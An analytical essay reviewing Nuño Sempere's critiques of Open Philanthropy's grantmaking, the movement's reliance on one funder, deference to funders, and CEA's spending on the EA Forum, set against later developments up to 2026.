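Sempere also wrote that Cockburn's "relative lack of quantitative inclination" plausibly contributed to worse grants. The commenter who had worked with her team objected that the review mixed speculative personal attacks with legitimate questions about cost-effectiveness. The commenter described the team as competent people working within a framework that Open Philanthropy had approved years earlier, and said a study of the programme's results would be more useful than guesses about motives.

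Sempere answered that people's strengths and flaws matter more when they are in charge of millions of dollars. He had held the review back for about three months. He could have published the estimates alone, but readers would have assumed that Open Philanthropy knew something he didn't, so he also had to examine how it made decisions. He also said that Cockburn could have declared at some point that $50M would do more good at GiveDirectly than at Just Impact. He called her failure to do so "at least a bit unflattering", but granted that heroism may be too harsh a standard.

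Sempere's remark about Cockburn's quantitative inclination is fair as professional criticism, and it is based on Open Philanthropy's account of hiring her. But he doesn't connect it to any particular grant, and it explains little about the delay. Cockburn was open about the 250x estimate, and her employers, who had the same numbers, made the decision to keep funding her programme.

### A peace pact between causes

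Sempere suspects that worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy's way of dividing money among causes, made the delay worse. Under a rule Karnofsky described in 2016, Open Philanthropy would fund each cause until returns fell sharply, or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. If the organisation applies the second condition strictly, the last dollar in every cause does about the same amount of good. For example, if the last dollar does 250 units of good in one cause and 1,000 in another, moving it gains 750, and further moves keep helping until the returns are equal.

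Sempere's "weak impression" is that the practice began as an approximation to this rule and turned into "more of a peace pact between different cause areas". Under such a pact, each team keeps its share and nobody gains much by comparing causes, so differences in the causes' returns grow unnoticed. He proposes comparing causes as well as possible, checking regularly whether the assumptions behind diversification still hold, and moving money towards the causes where an extra dollar does the most good.

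Criminal justice reform belonged to a portfolio where worldview diversification wasn't supposed to apply, a difficulty Sempere acknowledges. The staff also compared the programme with GiveWell's charities and published the result. If there was a pact, it didn't prevent the comparison, although it may have weakened the comparison's effect. Berger's 2019 remark about duties to fellow citizens offers some support for this reading, because he used it to argue for the existing grants.

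The proposal is strongest within a portfolio like this one, where the staff already had a common unit. Rebalancing between humans and hens, or between people now and people in the distant future, requires an exchange rate that nobody agrees on. A commenter pointed out that any division of the money implies such a rate anyway. Sempere thinks wise people would converge on one as they learned more, but he would count it as progress if a funder's rates just didn't contradict each other.

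### Red teams and bets

Sempere thought that someone who had noticed in 2017 that the programme was a poor use of money would have had trouble telling Open Philanthropy in a way it could use, and little incentive to try. His first remedy is to pay for criticism. Whenever the organisation puts a large sum into a new cause, it could offer a prize to the best red team (a group that looks for flaws in a plan), and a larger prize if the criticism changes the plan.

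His second remedy was to have outsiders bet real money on forecasts before Open Philanthropy made a decision. They would bet on large questions, such as whether it would come to regret entering a field. Its staff already made about one prediction for every $1M they gave away, but the officer responsible for a cause both made and graded them. Sempere says most of these predictions were about single grants and were meant for learning afterwards.

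He thought the most practical version for 2018 was a private bet with trusted advisers. Suppose Open Philanthropy gives a 60% chance that a named employee will later judge a grant worthwhile. An adviser who puts the chance at 30% can pay 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the employee judges otherwise. The adviser expects that contract to be worth 70 cents. Advisers who are often right make money, which gives them more independent influence. Sempere saw this as a benefit even if the bets never changed a grant.

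He concedes that such a system would have many problems. It would be hard to run at scale, and if anyone could join, people might manipulate it to win grants. Bettors would want interest on money they tie up for years. Prediction markets were mostly illegal in the United States when he wrote, and an adviser who had bet against a grant would have a reason to make it fail. Most awkwardly, an organisation with enough spare staff to run it could have watched the criminal justice programme more closely instead. He therefore suggested setting up a bet only when someone asked for one. A representative of Manifold, a prediction market site, offered to help, and said the main obstacle was that its team didn't understand how grantmaking works.

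Red teams look more useful here than bets, because the employee who settles a bet may share the optimism that led to the grant, and the results of advocacy can stay unclear for years. A paid critic in 2015 could at least have challenged the assumed chance of reform. But by 2019 Open Philanthropy had written much of the criticism itself, and neither remedy would have forced it to act sooner.

### Deference

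Sempere had thought of Open Philanthropy as "a highly intelligent unified agent to which I should likely defer", meaning that he should probably accept its judgement out of trust in the organisation, without checking its reasons. After the review, he saw more internal politics and division, and some poor decisions.

Gertler agreed with much of this. Open Philanthropy deliberately hires people with different worldviews, who have to compromise, and early decisions can create commitments that limit later ones. He advised against modelling it as a single agent with a single goal. He thought it would be "a good thing" if this led people to trust its decisions less.

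One commenter accepted doubts about the organisation's reasoning but didn't want the community to doubt its intentions. Another replied that discouraging people from voicing such doubts wouldn't remove them. The argument over the 2019 spike supports the second view. Sempere wrote openly that the pattern made him think of "some sort of nefariousness/shenanigans", and Gertler responded with budget figures that explained most of the pattern.

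Voicing doubts can be risky, though. Ozzie Gooen, who had given Sempere feedback on the draft, called Open Philanthropy a very intimidating target because many potential critics hope for its money, or for money from people who listen to it. Gooen was surprised and grateful that Gertler, after reading an earlier, less careful version, recommended publishing the review. Gooen also feared that people with grudges would use it as ammunition, which would make future evaluations riskier to publish. If Gooen is right about the incentives, a lack of public criticism is only weak evidence that a funder's decisions are good, which is a reason to defer to the funder less.

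Gooen didn't lower his own opinion of the organisation much. He assumed that some facts behind the programme would never become public, since large organisations often make compromises they can't explain openly. This is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the compromise was a good one, and an outsider who assumes that the hidden facts favour the funder is again deferring to it.

Almost three years later, deference still seemed to be common. Abraham Rowe, who had worked at charities inside and outside the movement, argued in *On deference to funders* (2025) that those inside it treat funders' opinions with unusual respect. He wrote that one organisation made a major change of strategy after about three sentences of feedback, without discussing it with the funder or anyone else. Two leaders told him that they had moved heavily towards a funder's view even though they didn't fully understand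 the argument. Rowe kept his examples anonymous and described the post as an unfinished draft in which he had low confidence, so they illustrate such deference but don't establish how common it is.

His explanation of why deference goes wrong is more persuasive. Funders can compare many projects, but grantees have strong reasons to hide failures, and charities avoid criticising each other for fear of looking like rivals for money. Funders therefore miss bad news that people in the field already know. They may also have little experience in the field. Rowe estimated that about one and a half of the six managers of the EA Animal Welfare Fund had done any direct animal welfare work. Eleanor McAree, who manages animal welfare grants, agreed with much of the post and said a grantee had recently admitted that a programme wasn't working, which she found refreshing because it was so rare.

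In the replies to Rowe, Gooen suggested that people follow Open Philanthropy more because it is powerful than because they respect it. A charity that depends on one funder has good reason to do what that funder likes. Daniela Yamamoto, a fundraiser, made a similar point about organisations that get 30–50% or more of their income from a few donors, but thought many of them also sincerely trust those donors' judgement.

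Another commenter, Jason, said that a charity may have to change its plans to keep its funding, but it doesn't have to conclude that the new plans are better. People tend to persuade themselves that whatever they are doing is worthwhile, and the funder's favoured ideas already get extra attention because they have money behind them. Anyone who also defers to the funder counts its opinion twice. Jason suggested that it might be right to give Open Philanthropy's opinions almost no weight when forming beliefs, even while acting on them.

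That goes too far where the funder has done research that others can check, such as David Roodman's review of prisons and crime. It applies better to the decision to fund a cause at all, where outsiders see the grant but few of the reasons for it.

Nick Laing, who runs a charity that gets only a minority of its funding from the movement, could hardly think of a situation in which he would defer to a funder. In his experience, funders outside the movement rarely ask for major changes, because people would see that as overreach. But he also described what he said people outside effective altruism call "chasing the money", where large charities keep changing their programmes to follow new funding, often into work they aren't equipped to do.

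## Concentrated funding and the running of the EA Forum

A charity can ignore a funder's opinion more easily when it has others to turn to. In *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, Sempere argues that most organisations in the movement have only one funder that matters, and he blames this for several of the movement's other faults.

### The argument for walking away

He starts by separating the philosophy from the movement. Someone could want to punish the people responsible for the 2008 financial crisis and still find Occupy Wall Street disappointing. In the same way, a person can want to do as much good as possible without wanting to work for the institutions that grew up around the idea. His case against those institutions goes like this:

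1. Open Philanthropy directs "something like 90%" of the movement's money. There are other donors, but a ten-person organisation that relied on them would have a very uncertain income.
2. In global health this does little harm, because GiveWell can estimate what a project achieves and the money follows the estimate. Nobody has a good way to show that one AI safety agenda is better than another, so there the decision depends on the personal judgement of a small group of grantmakers. Animal welfare is somewhere in between.
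3. These grantmakers are busy and slow to trust people, so applicants compete for access to them. Some even move to the San Francisco Bay Area to be nearby. Hiring more grantmakers wouldn't fix this, since charming applicants would still beat nerdy ones who do good work.
4. Criticism from below has no clear route to the top. Sempere disagreed with Open Philanthropy about forecasting, worldview diversification and the plan to give away Moskovitz's whole fortune in his lifetime, and he didn't feel heard.
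5. Members should therefore "walk away more often". They can take the money sometimes, but should stay able to leave, and some would do better to build a business and give away the profits themselves.

The third and fourth steps rest mostly on Sempere's own experience. In 2026, a former manager of CEA's grants to local groups described a related pressure. The programme had judged groups mainly by whether members got jobs that looked impactful, so organisers had a reason to push people towards those jobs even when they were a bad fit.

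### Testing the 90%

Sempere infers the 90% figure in a footnote, taking $450M as Open Philanthropy's giving in 2021 and guessing that everyone else together gave less than $45M. The only other donor he gives a figure for is the investor Jaan Tallinn, at $23M.

The guess was far too low. GiveWell raised $595M for itself and its recommended charities that year, including $304M (51%) from Open Philanthropy. Other donors gave the remaining $291M, more than six times Sempere's limit for the whole movement. With Tallinn's $23M added, Open Philanthropy's share of the movement's funding falls to 59% at most.

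Many of GiveWell's donors may have nothing to do with effective altruism, which is a reason to exclude GiveWell from the comparison. Sempere's $450M probably includes Open Philanthropy's gifts to the same charities, so those gifts have to be excluded too. That leaves about $146M from Open Philanthropy and $23M from Tallinn, which puts Open Philanthropy's share at 86%. The real share was lower because other people also gave, and the estimate is rough because the two sources may count grants at different times. So 90% is wrong for the movement as a whole, but not wildly wrong for the causes without a GiveWell, which are the ones Sempere's argument is about.

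Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem MCF 2025 memo*, put all "effective giving" in 2024 at about $1.2B, of which Open Philanthropy supplied over $600M, or about half. They saw some diversification, led by Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund.

### Funding in 2026

Coefficient Giving now takes in more outside money, and donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of its funds in 2025. This only partly addresses Sempere's complaint, because the same staff still choose the grants. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of charities that raise money for other charities, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026). CEA has taken over EA Funds, which used to be a separate place to apply for grants.

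Funding concentration has probably increased most in global health, where Sempere worried about it least. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175M to $1B. Other donors give GiveWell roughly $300M a year, according to *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025). If that still holds, Coefficient Giving accounts for over three-quarters of the money committed for 2026, up from half in 2021. On 30 November it promised another $3.5B for 2027 and 2028. Reid (2026) wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that spending sped up mainly because Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give sooner.

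The most likely counterweight is money from staff at AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the shares set aside for charity at about $144B on 23 November. That figure includes a company fund, stock that employees have pledged, and a company match of up to three shares for each one pledged. It excludes the seven founders' revocable promise to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112B at the offering price.

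Little of this has reached charities yet, and much of it may go to causes outside the movement. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Still, Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Berger said in July he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Pollard also spoke to the head of Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, who thought effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

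Donors from Anthropic would reduce the movement's dependence on one couple but tie more of its funding to one company's share price. They would also have a conflict of interest, because some of the groups they might fund exist to criticise or restrain AI companies.

Sempere had already raised this sort of concern about Open Philanthropy. A donor can fund AI safety work while holding shares in an AI company, a grantmaker can sit on such a company's board, and people close to grantmakers may find it easier to be heard. He corrected one passage after a grantmaker told him that a board seat had not come from the donor's investment. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The transfer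 deals with personal gain, but the nonprofit presumably still has more to give away when the shares rise.

### When Good Ventures left some causes

The best evidence for Sempere's view of the funder came three months after his essay, when Good Ventures withdrew from several small causes. According to commenters who knew the affected fields, these included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, but its main donor didn't want to fund that work.

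Moskovitz explained some of his reasons in the comments. He had limited energy for engaging with and defending unusual grants, and nobody had yet convinced him that insects should get money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about these causes take them over. These are reasonable concerns for a donor, but they don't show that shrimp welfare had become less cost-effective, and an organisation in that field could do little to prepare for them.

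The cuts did limited damage overall, and the budget for farm animals stayed the same. But a cut of less than 5% in a large funder's grants can take away nearly all the funding of a small field that depends on it. Open Philanthropy called such reliance on one donor "a structural risk". Moskovitz agreed that being the sole funder created problems and made it harder to bring in other funders. One commenter complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to build alternative grant programmes, and Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it.

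By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to fund work on digital minds, and to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work. The second change partly answers Sempere's complaint about the politics of Moskovitz's giving. Both changes still depended on what the same two people were willing to support.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Sempere also accuses the movement's leaders of a double standard. When ordinary members want to try something risky, they hear warnings about the unilateralist's curse and advice to build consensus first. Meanwhile Open Philanthropy gave $30M to OpenAI and funded economic policy advocacy that he thinks contributed to high US inflation in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

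The unilateralist's curse is a problem for groups in which any one member can act alone. Suppose a project would do slight harm, and each person who considers it has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it good. If ten people can each start the project and they judge it independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 82%, because the most optimistic of them decides for everybody.

A commenter on the essay argued that this makes Open Philanthropy's behaviour consistent. At the time of the OpenAI grant, Moskovitz may have been the only billionaire who approached giving in this way. No large group of similar donors had already considered the grant and rejected it, so he could just ask whether it was good on balance. Someone who wants to start an inflammatory protest group should worry more, because many people could have started one and nobody did.

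This is a good defence of the OpenAI grant. It works less well for the Anthropic investment, because the company had other investors, or for policy advocacy, which many donors can fund. Being the only one with the option also doesn't improve a funder's judgement. A lone funder still makes the 16% mistake, and with more money, so outside criticism matters just as much even if the curse doesn't apply.

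### Ideas and institutions

Another critic thought Sempere was attacking the wrong thing, because effective altruism is mainly a set of ideas. In this critic's view, the arguments for helping the very poor or ending factory farming would be just as strong if Moskovitz closed Open Philanthropy.

Sempere accepts the distinction, and his essay opens with it. He replied that people start with the ideas but then go through a "switcheroo" and end up trying to get a grant from Open Philanthropy or a job at one of a few organisations. Anyone who thinks of the movement only as a set of beliefs will miss this. The critic agreed that the switcheroo is bad and that leaders should be more accountable to the community, but didn't want to call the switcheroo effective altruism, so their remaining disagreement was mostly about terminology.

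The same critic's more substantial worry was that Sempere seemed to want more unconstrained maximising, when many members had concluded after FTX that the movement had too much of it. Sempere replied that he wants more ambition and quantification than there is now, but that this doesn't commit him to thinking more maximising is always better.

### Delegated initiative

Sempere wants leaders to adopt Auftragstaktik, the Prussian doctrine of delegated command. In *Auftragstaktik*, he asks why competent subordinates should work like "corporate drones" rather than special forces. In the 2024 essay, he applies this to grants. Open Philanthropy gave $8.5M to Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but he would have preferred many small experiments. He also notes that Nick Beckstead, who left Open Philanthropy to run the FTX Future Fund, helped design the fund very differently, with independent experts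 making grants on their own judgement.

Auftragstaktik needs a clear objective, but Sempere says in the essay's second step that nobody can measure progress towards one outside global health. A funder who gives $1M to an independent AI safety grantmaker has no obvious way to tell a year later whether the grantmaker did well. Sempere accepts that independence needs "a system of incentivization and control", but he doesn't describe one in the short essay.

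Coefficient Giving's largest recent delegation fits this pattern. GiveWell will directly grant the $2B for malaria in Coefficient Giving's November pledge, in a field where it can count nets and estimate deaths prevented. In his letter on 2025, Berger also said he wanted to let junior staff make more decisions and to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", as Coefficient Giving put it. This is close to Sempere's position, although he would presumably want people outside the organisation to have more autonomy too.

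### What the forum cost

In *Brief thoughts on CEA's stewardship of the EA Forum*, Sempere called the forum "a small, concrete case study" for a larger piece he was writing. It is a suitable example because the forum's users don't pay for it. He thought Open Philanthropy was the only donor that could realistically cover the forum's budget.

The post describes how the forum's front page changed over time. It was a plain list in 2018–2019, then had a sidebar that grew in 2021 and 2022 and split in two in 2023, when CEA also added reactions and new symbols for featured posts. The forum cost about $2M a year and employed eight people in July 2023, with six listed a few months later. It started with a single moderator, and the larger team that followed acted against some disagreeable people Sempere liked, though he checked the log and found that such actions were infrequent.

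Sempere's preferred model is Hacker News, a technology forum with about 5 million monthly users, three moderators, and a design that has barely changed. By that standard, he thought the EA Forum was worth having but the last $1.5M of its annual spending had made it worse.

Sempere then tried to argue against his own position. He supposed that the forum has 500,000 visitors a year and that the recent improvements keep 1% of them involved in the movement. At $10,000 each, those 5,000 people would be worth $50M, or 25 times the budget.

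Sempere doesn't believe the 1% figure. He thinks people use it to model a small influence when the true rate is often 0.01%. At that rate, the forum would win over 50 people, worth $500,000 in total, or a quarter of its cost. It breaks even at 0.04%, or one visitor in 2,500. He adds that if four organisations are all needed to win someone over, each should get a quarter of the credit, which raises the break-even rate to 0.16%. He had no measured rate, so his argument shows that the defence depends heavily on a guess, but it doesn't show that the forum was a waste.

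### Cheng's reply

Sarah Cheng, who worked on the forum at CEA, replied a year later in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* (Cheng 2024) that $2M was the highest budget the team ever had, and that it lasted only about six months in 2023. By October 2024 the team had six people and a budget of about $1.6M, of which $960,000 was staff costs. She estimated that staff time on the forum cost an average of roughly $860,000 a year, excluding time spent on other projects. The real figure could be lower because some staff took voluntary pay cuts.

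These figures weaken one of Sempere's recommendations. He had suggested going back to one developer and one content person, which he thought would save over $1M a year. At about $160,000 per person, cutting six positions to two would have saved about $640,000 in direct staff costs, plus any related overheads.

Cheng also defended the features, saying that a front-page section for short, informal posts had encouraged more discussion and that the developers of LessWrong, a related site, had copied it. Automatic narration produced about eight hours of listening a day, while her own best post had received about 23 hours of attention in total.

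On cost-effectiveness, Cheng reported that CEA had estimated the value of one additional engineer, using a model with over 100 factors, and that the whole 90% interval was above break-even. CEA hadn't published the model, and its staff did not fully agree about it. Cheng understandably thought writing it up would take too much time away from improving the forum, but Sempere had asked for a public estimate, and an unpublished one can't settle the dispute. Her later experience also counts somewhat against the estimate. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026) wrote that she was surprised by how little the technical work had done to stop engagement from falling.

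### The forum since 2023

Use of the forum fell steadily from early 2023 through 2024. Cheng, who became interim head in August 2024, concluded that the team had been working on the software to the detriment of the community. She shifted its effort to finding good authors and running events, and at first thought the forum was probably understaffed. But CEA wanted growth across all its programmes, and the forum got less of the team's time. The work on it dropped from about five full-time posts to two in 2025, and to a little over one and a half in 2026. Cheng left that summer for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and handed the forum to Toby Tremlett.

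Sempere had predicted in October 2023 that CEA would probably have to return to about two people, and it did, roughly two years later. He was less accurate about the reason. He expected donors to stop paying, but Cheng describes a change of priorities, in which about half of her team's capacity in 2025 went to supporting other parts of CEA. The forum shrank much more than the team did, so CEA may not have saved the money he wanted it to.

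The cuts were also a rough test of his main claim. Engagement stopped declining in 2025 even as the forum lost more than half its staff time, which suggests that many of those positions weren't needed to keep people reading. But the smaller team was running software that the larger one had built, and Cheng doesn't fully trust engagement as a measure because she found that drama attracts the most engagement and produces the worst comments.

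CEA has moved further from Sempere on moderation. In June 2025 the moderators began taking some weaker posts by new users off the front page. A commenter worried that this could hide criticism from throwaway accounts, and Cheng replied that anyone could see which posts had been moved and challenge the decision. By 2026 she favoured rejecting some posts, as LessWrong does, and preferred a smaller, healthier forum to a larger one. Sempere might welcome the higher standard, since he disliked how much the site catered to newcomers, but he had wanted moderators who would "lightly" guide the discussion.
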